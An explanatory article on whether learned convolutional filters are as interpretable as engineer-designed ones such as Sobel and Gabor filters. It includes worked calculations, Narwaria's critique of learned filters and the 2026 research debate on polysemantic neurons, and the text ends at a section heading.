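# Interpretability of learned and engineer-specified convolutional filters

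## What a convolutional filter is, and two ways to obtain one

A convolutional filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights that slides across a signal or an image and computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it at each position. Depending on its weights, a filter can blur or sharpen a photograph, find edges in it, or remove hiss from a recording. Convolutional neural networks, which people use to classify images, sounds and other signals, consist largely of layers of these filters, and the output of each layer is the input to the next.

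To make an engineer-specified filter, an engineer chooses the weights, or the family they must belong to, for a stated purpose. To make a learned filter, a computer starts with random weights and adjusts them on example data until the network's answers are good enough. The two methods can be combined. An engineer-specified filter inside a network is *fixed* if training doesn't change its weights. A filter is *constrained* if training can adjust it only within limits, or within a formula, set beforehand.

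Some researchers hold that learned filters lack engineering meaning, and that engineers should fix or constrain filters before training. Others hold that people can interpret trained filters perfectly well, or that interpreting them explains little about a network's decisions. Much of the dispute is about how much accuracy a network loses when an engineer specifies its filters, and whether interpretable filters make its decisions explainable.

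### The sliding sum

A 5×5-pixel patch of a greyscale image has a step edge down the middle, with brightness 50 on the left and 10 on the right. Next to it is the 3×3 Sobel edge filter.

```
patch                     filter

50  50  50  10  10         1   0  -1
50  50  50  10  10         2   0  -2
50  50  50  10  10         1   0  -1
50  50  50  10  10
50  50  50  10  10
```

We first place the filter over the top left corner, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add the nine products. The left column of the filter contributes 50 + 100 + 50 = 200, the middle column 0, and the right column −200, so the sum is 0, as it should be where there is no edge. When we move the filter one pixel to the right, its right column lies on dark pixels and contributes only −(10 + 20 + 10) = −40, so the sum is 160. Another step to the right gives 160 again, because the filter still straddles the edge.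 All rows of the patch are alike, so every row of the output is 0, 160, 160.

The output is smaller than the input. When an m×n filter moves one pixel at a time over an H×W image with no padding around the border, it produces (H − m + 1) × (W − n + 1) values, here 3×3 (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). The filter has nine weights however large the image is. If the edge moves two pixels, the response moves two pixels with it.

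Strictly speaking, convolution flips the filter in both directions before sliding it. The formula, as Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, writes it, is

(I ∗ K)(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(i, j) · I(x − i, y − j)

where I is the image and K the filter. The example above left out the flip, which makes it a correlation (plus signs in place of the minus signs). Most image libraries do the same, and so do the "convolutional" layers of neural networks. For a symmetric blur filter the flip changes nothing. For Sobel it changes the sign, and 160 becomes −160. For a learned filter it hardly matters, since training can arrive at the reversed weights just as easily.

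### Why Sobel has those weights

The nine Sobel weights are the outer product of two short filters, the smoothing filter (1, 2, 1) written as a column and the difference filter (1, 0, −1) written as a row. Each weight is the product of one column entry and one row entry. For instance, the −2 at the right of the middle row is 2 × (−1), because the smoothing filter doubles the middle row and the difference filter subtracts the right side.

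MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of an online computer vision textbook, factors the Sobel filter further. The difference filter (1, 0, −1) is (1, −1) convolved with (1, 1), and (1, 2, 1) is (1, 1) convolved with itself. Sobel is therefore equivalent to one subtraction and three additions of neighbouring values.

The subtraction finds the edge, and the smoothing reduces noise. Two neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same true brightness, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it. The noise doesn't cancel. If it is independent in each pixel with variance σ², the difference has noise variance 2σ². Averaging up and down, along the edge, reduces this noise without blurring the edge.

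Birchfield measured the effect on a flat, noisy region, after scaling each filter to give the same response to an ideal step. The output noise (standard deviation) was 20.93 for the plain filter (−1, 0, 1) and 12.97 for Sobel. An AI model wrote most of Birchfield's text, so the figures need checking. A filter multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This factor is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the plain filter and √12/4 ≈ 0.87 for the scaled Sobel. The calculated ratio of Sobel noise to plain-filter noise is therefore 0.61, and the measured ratio is 0.62.

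The Prewitt filter, which smooths with (1, 1, 1), did better than Sobel on this measure, at 12.29. The Scharr filter, which smooths with (3, 10, 3), was noisier, at 14.32, but its designer had optimised the weights to estimate the edge's direction accurately.

### Frequency response

Engineers usually describe a filter by its frequency response as well as its weights. The frequency response is how much of each frequency the filter lets through. Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a filter with constant weights can strengthen, weaken or delay each wave but cannot add new frequencies. For a sampled signal, the frequency Ω runs from 0, a constant signal, to π, the fastest possible alternation (+1, −1, +1, −1).

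The two-tap difference filter (0.5, −0.5) shows how this works. Its output at sample n is

y[n] = 0.5·x[n] − 0.5·x[n−1]

Feed it a constant 7 and it gives 3.5 − 3.5 = 0. Feed it the fastest alternation and it gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, then −1, and so on: the signal passes at full strength. For the frequencies in between, put in the complex wave e^(jΩn), where j is the square root of −1. The same wave comes out, multiplied by

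H(Ω) = 0.5 − 0.5·e^(−jΩ) = j·e^(−jΩ/2)·sin(Ω/2)

The factors in front only shift the wave in time, and sin(Ω/2) multiplies its amplitude. A wave that repeats every six samples (Ω = π/3) keeps half its amplitude, and one that repeats every four samples keeps 0.71 of it. This is a high-pass filter. Changing the minus to a plus gives a two-sample moving average, which is low-pass.

The same method shows that Sobel's left-to-right response is proportional to sin Ω, which is zero at both ends of the frequency range. Sobel's output is therefore zero everywhere on alternating black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, even though they are full of edges. This is hard to see from the nine weights.

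### Gabor filters

Sobel responds to more or less any change from left to right. An engineer who wants stripes of one particular width and slant can use a Gabor filter instead, after Dennis Gabor, who introduced the one-dimensional form in 1946. It is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window. In the version with a cosine wave, MIT's *Filter Banks*, from the same textbook, gives it as

g(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)) · cos(u₀x + v₀y)

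where x and y are distances from the filter's centre, and

- u₀ and v₀ together set the frequency and the orientation. The stripes repeat every 2π/√(u₀² + v₀²) pixels and lie at right angles to the direction (u₀, v₀).
- σ sets the width of the window.
- The choice of cosine or sine sets the phase. The cosine version responds most to a line through the centre, the sine version to a step.

The window's width involves a trade-off. The frequency response of a Gabor filter is also bell-shaped, with a width proportional to 1/σ, so a wide window picks out a narrow range of frequencies but gives little information about where the stripes are. The weights of the cosine version, unlike those of the sine version, do not quite sum to zero, so it also responds to uniform brightness. With v₀ = 0, this response is about 2% of the peak if σ is three times 1/u₀. If σ equals 1/u₀, the filter responds more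 to uniform brightness than to the stripes it was meant to detect.

Birchfield also tested orientation, with four Gabor filters and four bars at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The 0° filter's response was 2,580 to the 0° bar, 612 to each diagonal bar and 343 to the 90° bar. The other three filters also responded most to the bar that matched their orientation.

### Filters inside a network

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so a network receives it as three arrays, or channels. An ordinary filter covers all the channels at once. A "3×3" filter on a colour image therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, one 3×3 slice per channel, and it adds the results from the three slices into a single number at each position. MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describe how k filters turn one image into k new ones, which are the channels (or feature maps) that the next layer takes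 as input.

According to the textbook *Deep Learning*, a convolutional layer with M×M filters, C input channels and C_out output channels has (M²C + 1)·C_out adjustable weights and biases. The 1 counts the bias, a constant that each filter adds to its output. Even a single layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,856 of these numbers.

Splitting the convolution into two steps takes fewer weights. In the first step, a *depthwise convolution*, each filter acts on only one channel, so 64 channels need 64 flat 3×3 filters, or 576 weights. The second step, *pointwise mixing*, is a 1×1 convolution that forms weighted sums of the 64 channels at each position without involving neighbouring pixels. With 128 outputs, it takes 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights. Leaving out biases, the two steps use 8,768 weights, compared with 73,728 for a standard 3×3 convolution. The split also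 helps anyone who wants to interpret the filters, because each depthwise filter is a flat grid of nine numbers, like a Sobel filter.

The network applies a nonlinear function between layers, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU keeps the response of the Sobel filter above to edges from bright to dark (160 stays 160) and removes its response to edges from dark to bright (−160 becomes 0). Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because two convolutions in a row equal one convolution with a larger filter. For example, applying (1, 1) twice is the same as applying (1, 2, 1) once.

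ReLU also limits how much a frequency response explains, because the response describes a filter exactly but not the ReLU that follows it. When ReLU sets the negative half of a pure wave to zero, it gives the wave a positive average and adds higher frequencies.

### How training sets the weights

Early networks used filters designed by hand. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1969 network did, and as late as 1988 a digit recogniser from Yann LeCun's group had 18 hand-designed filters, and only the layers after them were trained. By 1989 the group was training whole networks, including the filters.

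The usual recipe, as Farag (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Convolutional Neural Layers*, sums it up, starts from random weights and uses backpropagation and gradient descent to minimise a loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the output back, to find how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight (the gradient). Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

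w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for one weight is a sum over all positions.

Suppose we train a two-tap filter to match the difference filter (0.5, −0.5), starting from the weights (0.1, 0.2). The first example has inputs 3 and 1, for which the correct output is 1. The filter gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is −3 for the first weight and −1 for the second, so one training step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weights to (0.25, 0.25). The output is now exactly 1 and the loss on this example is zero, but (0.25, 0.25) is a *smoothing* filter. On a second example, with inputs 1 and 1, it gives 0.5 when the correct output is 0. Only (0.5, −0.5) fits both examples, and repeated steps on the two bring the weights closer to it.

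The data determine the weights in that toy case, but not in a network. A network's loss depends on the final answer, many layers later, and many different sets of weights produce the same answers. The loss does not favor the sets whose values can be explained. For example, doubling a filter's weights and bias while halving the weights that the next layer applies to its channel leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged.

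The filters in a layer start at random values because, if they all began at zero, they would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. Birchfield tested this on a small fully connected network with four hidden units and a two-class problem. The network stayed at 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, when its weights started at zero, and reached 100.0% when they started at random values. The size of the random values also matters, and a common rule for ReLU networks sets their standard deviation to √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each filter, or about 0.06 for a 3×3 filter over 64 channels.

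### Three tests of a readable filter

Narwaria (2023) points out in *Explainable Machine Learning*, a lecture note for signal-processing engineers, that an engineer can see from a hand-specified filter's frequency response that it is low-pass, predict some properties of its output without running it, and recalculate it for a new cutoff frequency. Each of these abilities can be stated as a more general test.

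1. **Naming.** Can a person name what the filter responds to?
2. **Prediction.** Can a person predict its output on a new input?
3. **Recalculation.** Can a person work out new weights when the requirement changes?

The Sobel filter passes all three. It responds to vertical edges. On a clean vertical step, its output is four times the height of the step, so a step of 40 gives 160. Swapping its rows and columns makes it respond to horizontal edges instead. A Gabor filter passes even more easily, because its formula already contains the requirement. For example, doubling u₀ and v₀ tunes it to stripes half as wide.

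The prediction test should count only predictions made from a description of the filter, such as its frequency response, because anyone who has the weights can compute the output from them. Learned filters can be described this way too, since any single-channel filter has a frequency response, however its weights were set. Prediction is harder when a filter spans 64 channels, each the output of earlier filters and a ReLU, because a person then has to know what every channel represents.

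Recalculation is the most demanding of the three because it needs a rule for calculating weights from a requirement. Training doesn't provide such a rule, so engineers usually adapt a learned filter by retraining it on new data. If a learned filter happens to be close to a Gabor filter, though, an engineer could fit σ, u₀ and v₀ to its weights and recalculate from the formula.

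## The case that learned filters lack engineering meaning

Manish Narwaria, a signal-processing researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, argues that learned filters fail those tests. Narwaria takes a filter that engineers can analyse, trains small neural networks to copy it, and compares what an engineer can do with the original and with the copies.

### A moving average and four copies

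The filter is the two-sample moving average, y[n] = 0.5·x[n] + 0.5·x[n−1]. The magnitude of its frequency response is cos(Ω/2), which is 1 for a constant signal and 0 for a signal that changes sign at every sample. Narwaria puts the cutoff at Ω = π/2, where the magnitude has dropped to about 0.7. At 8,000 samples per second, this is 2 kHz.

Suppose the unwanted part of the signal starts at 1.25 kHz (Ω = 5π/16) instead. An engineer can average three samples rather than two. The response becomes |1 + 2cos Ω|/3, which is 0.70 at the new cutoff, as required. It falls to zero at Ω = 2π/3 but then rises to a third at the highest frequency (Narwaria's figure is about 0.35), so some of the highest frequencies leak through. Weighting the three samples (1, 2, 1)/4 removes the leak but raises the response at 1.25 kHz to 0.78. The engineer can work all of this out with a few lines of algebra and no data,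 and then has to decide whether removing the leak matters more than meeting the cutoff.

Narwaria then trained four networks to do the job of the two-sample filter, which is to output the average of two numbers. Three have a single hidden layer of two units and six weights, and differ only in their nonlinear function. One uses ReLU. Another uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant α instead of turning them into zero. The third uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. The fourth network also uses leaky ReLU but has three hidden layers and 17 weights. After training on 1,000 pairs of numbers, all four had a mean squared error of about 0.0001, and they did as well on 200 new pairs.

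The ReLU network, with its trained weights, is

```
y = max(0,  0.8283 · max(0, 0.6994·x₁ + 0.7760·x₂)
          − 0.1796 · max(0, 0.4329·x₁ + 0.8067·x₂))
```

where x₁ and x₂ are the two samples. It is a low-pass filter, since it copies one, but it is hard to see that from the formula. For Narwaria this missing link between the weights and their effect on the signal is what "black box" means.

This leads to several practical complaints. There may be no general procedure for changing these six weights to move the cutoff to 1.25 kHz. An engineer who needs to shrink the network for a small device can find out which weights to remove or round off only by trial and error. No one can find a weakness like the leak above by inspection, so the only option is to compare outputs with the right answers. These problems arise with only six weights, whereas ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has more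 than 25 million, so size alone can't explain them.

### Multiplying the layers out

Narwaria leaves the formula there. What follows is a calculation made here from the published weights.

If both hidden sums are positive, the inner ReLUs change nothing, and the two layers collapse into one weighted sum:

- weight on x₁: 0.8283 × 0.6994 − 0.1796 × 0.4329 = 0.502
- weight on x₂: 0.8283 × 0.7760 − 0.1796 × 0.8067 = 0.498

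The result is the moving average. The weights can't be interpreted individually, but their product can, and computing it takes four multiplications and two subtractions. Both hidden sums are positive whenever both samples are, so for any positive signal an engineer can write down the network's frequency response and see that it is low-pass.

The same reading also shows a fault in the network. For the input (−1, −1), both hidden sums are negative and both ReLUs give zero, so the network outputs 0, whereas the moving average is −1. The network outputs 0 whenever the true average is negative. ReLU therefore removes the lower half of a wave that oscillates around zero and adds extra frequencies.

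The 200 test pairs didn't reveal this fault, so they almost certainly included no negative averages. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the fault alone would raise the mean squared error to about 0.083, some 800 times the reported figure. The missed fault partly supports Narwaria's warning against judging a network only by its outputs, although it was found by examining the weights of the supposed black box.

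The two leaky ReLU networks collapse in the same way for positive inputs.

| Network | Weights | Equivalent filter | Response to a constant | Response to the fastest alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 2 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ReLU | 6 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Leaky ReLU, one hidden layer | 6 | 0.533, 0.472 | 1.005 | 0.061 |
| Leaky ReLU, three hidden layers | 17 | 0.516, 0.476 | 0.992 | 0.040 |

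The last column assumes that the samples alternate around a positive level and that none is negative. The leaky networks have nearly the same fault as the ReLU network. For (−1, −1), the leaky network with a single hidden layer gives about −α², which is −0.0001 if α is 0.01.

The sigmoid network best supports Narwaria's position. The sigmoid isn't linear over any range, so the layers never collapse exactly into a single filter. For small changes around (0.5, 0.5), the network behaves like a filter with weights 0.60 and 0.60, and around (0, 0) like one with weights 0.17 and 0.16. It is low-pass in both places, but it amplifies slow changes by a fifth in the middle of the range and cuts them to a third near zero. It also outputs 0.05 when both samples are zero. An engineer would call this distortion. These local descriptions are useful, but they don't amount to a single frequency response,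 and finding them takes calculus at every level of interest.

The multiplied-out form also helps with compression. A single hidden unit with input weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an output weight of 1 does everything useful that the ReLU network does, so three of the network's six weights are unnecessary.

Recalculation is different, and I think Narwaria's point mostly survives there.

The network has only two inputs, and any two-sample filter that passes a constant signal unchanged has a gain of at least 0.88 at 1.25 kHz. An engineer could add a third input and choose weights whose products are each one third, but this redesign would rely on the theory of moving averages and use nothing from the trained weights.

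The method also gets harder to use as networks grow. A ReLU network computes a different weighted sum for each pattern of units that are on and off. Two hidden units can produce up to four patterns, while 64 can produce up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, and a convolutional layer has a separate ReLU for every channel at every position. An engineer can still multiply out the weights for any one image, but the result describes the network's behaviour only on images that produce the same pattern.

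### Many networks for one filter

Narwaria's other main point is that the moving average has a single description, while the networks trained to reproduce it can be described in many ways. All four networks fit the same filter, and anyone could train more by changing the number of layers or units. Narwaria asks which network's explanation an engineer should trust, and whether networks that do the same thing should have the same explanation. If they should, someone has to show that their very different weights are equivalent. If not, one physical process has several conflicting explanations.

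The table above largely answers the question for the ReLU and leaky ReLU copies. Their weights look very different, but multiplied out they are all close to (0.5, 0.5). The explanations therefore agree when they describe what the network computes rather than how it stores that computation. The sigmoid copy agrees only roughly, and it also computes something slightly different.

In an earlier paper, *Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?*, Narwaria (2021) makes the point with real image classifiers, for which nobody has a short formula to compare. Narwaria gave two photographs of zebras to two trained networks, DenseNet and Inception-ResNet, and both recognised the zebra each time with a probability above 0.9. Narwaria then used LIME, a method to estimate which image regions mattered most to a decision, and kept the top two regions. For DenseNet, they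 lay on the legs in one photograph and the middle of the body in the other. For Inception-ResNet, they lay on the legs and face in one photograph and on the face and the middle of the body in the other.

With m images, n networks and p explanation methods, there could be m × n × p explanations of what a zebra is. Narwaria grants that the explanation method may be at fault. Explanations also may not need to match across images, because a person might recognise one zebra by its legs and another by its face, depending on what is in view. Differences between networks on the same photograph are harder to explain this way, because the same parts of the zebra are in view.

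Some of the non-uniqueness is harmless. Swapping the two hidden units of the ReLU network, along with their output weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Neither does rescaling a unit and undoing it in the next layer, as with the doubled filter earlier. A layer with 256 channels has 256! possible orders, a number with 507 digits, and each channel can have any positive scale.

Reordering only renames the channels, though, and rescaling doesn't change the shape of a filter's frequency response, so a Sobel filter multiplied by ten is still a Sobel filter. These symmetries do rule out comparing two networks channel by channel without first matching the channels, or using a weight's size to measure its importance. The output weight −0.1796 looks minor beside 0.8283, but an equivalent network has −1.796 in its place.

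Without a ReLU between two layers, the freedom would be much greater, because one could replace the channels with almost any set of mixtures of them, as long as the next layer undid the mixing. ReLU generally prevents this because it acts on each channel separately, which gives some reason to hope that individual channels mean something.

### What gets harder in a large network

First-layer filters act on pixels, so a person can display the 27 weights of a 3×3 colour filter as a tiny picture. In a deeper layer, a 3×3 filter over 256 channels has 2,304 weights in 256 slices, one for each channel. If the slice for channel 17 looks exactly like a Sobel filter for vertical edges, it finds vertical edges only in that channel, and what the channel represents depends on earlier filters. The other 255 slices add their results to the same sum and may cancel this one.

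Small filters also have coarse frequency responses. The response of a three-sample average first reaches zero two-thirds of the way up the frequency range, while that of an eleven-sample average does so less than a fifth of the way up. The band-pass filter (0.5, 0, −0.5) keeps at least 0.7 of its peak response over half the range. An engineer who calculates the response of a learned 3×3 slice can usually tell that it smooths or responds to edges in some direction, but not much more. Large networks get their selectivity from many such filters in sequence, and the ReLUs between them mean that no single frequency response describes the whole sequence.

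Some filters do nothing. If a ReLU is off for every example in the training data, the gradient for the weights before it is zero, so training doesn't change them. Training also barely changes a filter whose output the next layer multiplies by a number close to zero. Such filters often keep their random initial appearance, but not always. Suppose one of Narwaria's hidden units had the weights −0.4 and −0.8. These are the weights of a smoothing filter with its sign reversed, but the unit would never turn on for positive signals, so someone who named it from its weights would correctly describe a filter that the network doesn't use.

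### Filters that respond to unrelated things

Because the weights of deep filters are hard to read, researchers often study what makes the filters respond. They usually call each filter's output channel a *unit* or *neuron*.

*Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), was an influential early attempt to do this at scale. They assembled 63,305 images annotated with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, many of them labelled pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the parts of the images where its responses were in its top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with each concept's labelled regions, dividing the area the two shared by the area that either covered, over the whole dataset. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04.

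That threshold is low, since a channel and a concept that cover equal areas pass when just under 8% of each overlaps. But a channel's regions cover only 0.5% of the total area by design, so for a concept that covers 5%, even a perfect detector scores no more than 0.1. The label is best taken as the closest match in a list, and many channels labeled "dog" will also respond strongly to other things.

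Bau and colleagues also replaced the channels with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information but included fewer concept detectors, which is evidence that a channel is not just an arbitrary direction in the network's activity.

The method gives each channel one best label, though. Gupta and Kumar (2025) point out in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* that it isn't designed for *polysemantic* channels, which match several distinct concepts. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting such units, describes one that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

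The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network that represents more features than it has neurons stores them as overlapping combinations, so each neuron takes part in several. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives this as the standard account and says that individual neurons often respond strongly to concepts that people would consider unrelated. It adds that a network may use coherent concepts for which people have no words. A filter that detects such a concept would fail the naming test even though it is not a mixture.

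Gupta and Kumar tried to measure how common the problem is in ResNet-50. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, used the image-and-text model CLIP to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and sorted the patches into two to five clusters. A channel scored high if its clusters were well separated, matched different class labels, and had clear verbal descriptions. Channels in the last of the network's four main stages scored significantly higher than those in the third. Pasting in a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters raised the channel's activation more than pasting in a control patch did, so the clusters contain things that activate the channel.

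Those things may still be related. The dataset has 200 classes, and a channel that responds to dogs in general could produce one cluster per breed, each with its own class label, and score as polysemantic. The method as described also seems to contain a mistake. To find out how well separated the clusters would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' number lists together. A rotation leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the rotated data should cluster exactly as well as the original, and the comparison can't show whether the separation is better than chance. The other two parts of the score don't have this problem.

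*ConceptFlow* (2025) found a trend closer to the opposite. In a network trained on coloured handwritten digits, early-layer filters were associated with a broad range of low-level concepts, while last-layer filters were associated more sharply with particular classes, such as the digit 7. The two results may be compatible, since classifying ten digits is much easier than classifying a thousand kinds of object, and the measures differ. But they are not enough to conclude that filters in general become more mixed with depth.

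### The 2026 defence of single neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is partly responsible for making the cat-and-car neuron famous. It argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights, and it introduced the phenomenon of superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, took back the part about superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, writing that the canonical examples were misread. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers the car from the dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same shape.

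Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, other V shapes of the same size should activate the neuron, and cats and cars with the V removed should not.

Both examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network for classifying images, so they bear directly on learned filters. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to the weak tools of the time. Architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret,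 with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

If that holds up, polysemantic filters result largely from particular designs, and an engineer could avoid many of them by choosing a better architecture, without specifying any filters. However, Cammarata alone judged what counts as "easily interpretable", and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

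The essay's other well-known figure comes from preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Neurons in this model can have positive and negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later also "do it yourself". This history is understandable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

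A language-model neuron forms a weighted sum of all the channels at one position in the text, as pointwise mixing does in an image network. It has no spatial pattern or frequency response, so it is not a convolutional filter in the ordinary sense. Results about such neurons can support the claim that channels deep in a network have nameable meanings, but they are not evidence about whether a 3×3 grid of weights makes sense to an engineer.

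The same limit applies to work from Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron in a language model adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

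The 1% counts only neurons that add more than one concept at once. It leaves out a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, although that neuron is polysemantic in the usual sense. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know what a neuron is doing in a particular case, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that neurons respond to unrelated things across a whole dataset.

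*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closest to the prediction test. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this an easy test. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with a word-by-word simulation, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

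Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If few neurons matter at a time, a person has fewer to interpret. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate out the concepts in the first.

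The number of neurons needed depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

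Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. The news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

Convolutional networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, based on individual neurons with explanations based on principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in their activity. The explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could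 again attribute this result to the architecture, but testing that would require the same comparison on a modern convolutional network.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, including that the neuron activates on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, and plays one causal role. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron plays one causal role but activates on inputs that have little in common.

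A neuron could meet all five criteria and still fail Narwaria's, because an engineer might have no way to work out new weights when the requirement changes from 2 kHz to 1.25 kHz, or from cats to foxes.

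## The case that learned filters can be read

Many learned filters resemble ones that engineers had already designed. Researchers have found Gabor filters in image classifiers and low-pass filters in models of turbulence. Some researchers have replaced learned filters with standard ones, or written the weights by hand, to check whether they understood what the network was doing.

### Gabor filters in the first layer

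Many of the first-layer filters that AlexNet learned for classifying photographs in 2012 are small striped patches that fade towards their borders, much like Gabor filters. Others are coloured blobs and edges. Most image networks since then have learned similar first-layer filters.

The usual explanation is that natural images consist largely of contours at many scales and angles, and that matching a contour is a useful first step towards recognising almost anything. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to describe patches of natural photographs with as few active filters as possible, and got small, striped filters. Their method used no labels or convolution, which suggests that the images alone can be enough to produce such filters.

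In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) offer a three-step explanation based on convolution rather than on images.

1. Any filter turns a pure wave into the same wave multiplied by a number, as the difference filter did earlier. Mathematicians call such waves the *eigenfunctions* of convolution.
2. A wave goes on forever, but a filter covers only a few pixels. To describe what is happening near one point, multiply the wave by a window w(x) that is highest in the centre. This gives w(x)·e^(ju·x), where u sets the frequency and direction.
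3. The frequency response of this windowed wave is the response of the window, moved from zero to u. It therefore passes frequencies near u and weakens the rest, which makes it an oriented band-pass filter. If the window is a bell curve, it is a Gabor filter.

Hadji and Wildes conclude that convolutional networks should learn oriented filters in every layer, whatever the training data. They cite 1986 work by Ralph Linsker in which such filters emerged even though the inputs were random noise.

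The derivation shows that Gabor filters are a convenient way to describe an image locally, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The first step holds for every filter, even one with random weights, because the eigenfunction is the input, not the filter. A windowed wave isn't an eigenfunction, since filtering generally changes the wave's shape.

Their explanation also predicts that the same architecture should learn the same kind of filter from any training task, but there is evidence against this. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained copies of ResNet-34 on the same photographs. One copy learned from the correct labels. Another learned to reproduce the predictions of a network that had received the photographs only through an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness and so mostly picks up edges. The copy trained on labels had noisy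 first-layer filters, while the other copy's were smooth, and some looked like Gabor filters.

This result doesn't fit a simple version of the natural-image explanation either, because both copies saw the same photographs. The filters evidently also depend on what the network has to predict. The second copy had smoother filters but was less accurate, at 53.5% compared with 73.9% for the first. Kihara and colleagues attribute the gap to the event-camera network, which was only 48.4% accurate. A third copy, which learned from both sources, reached 69.7%, but its filters were on average hardly smoother than those of the first.

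Hadji and Wildes also tested their prediction directly by fitting the Gabor formula to every convolutional filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They measured the root-mean-square difference between the weights and the fit. For AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in each later layer. They judged these errors small, since adding about 6% noise to a perfect Gabor filter produces an error of 0.04.

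But whether 0.02 is small depends on the size of the weights. A 3×3 filter over 256 channels starts with weights of about 0.03 under the common rule for initial weights, so a fit that set all nine weights of a slice to zero would have an error of only about 0.03. Hadji and Wildes don't describe rescaling the filters first or fitting random filters for comparison. The formula also has at least three adjustable numbers to fit only nine weights. The fits are therefore weak evidence about the deeper layers, where both the filters and the weights are small.

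### Frequency responses in models of turbulence

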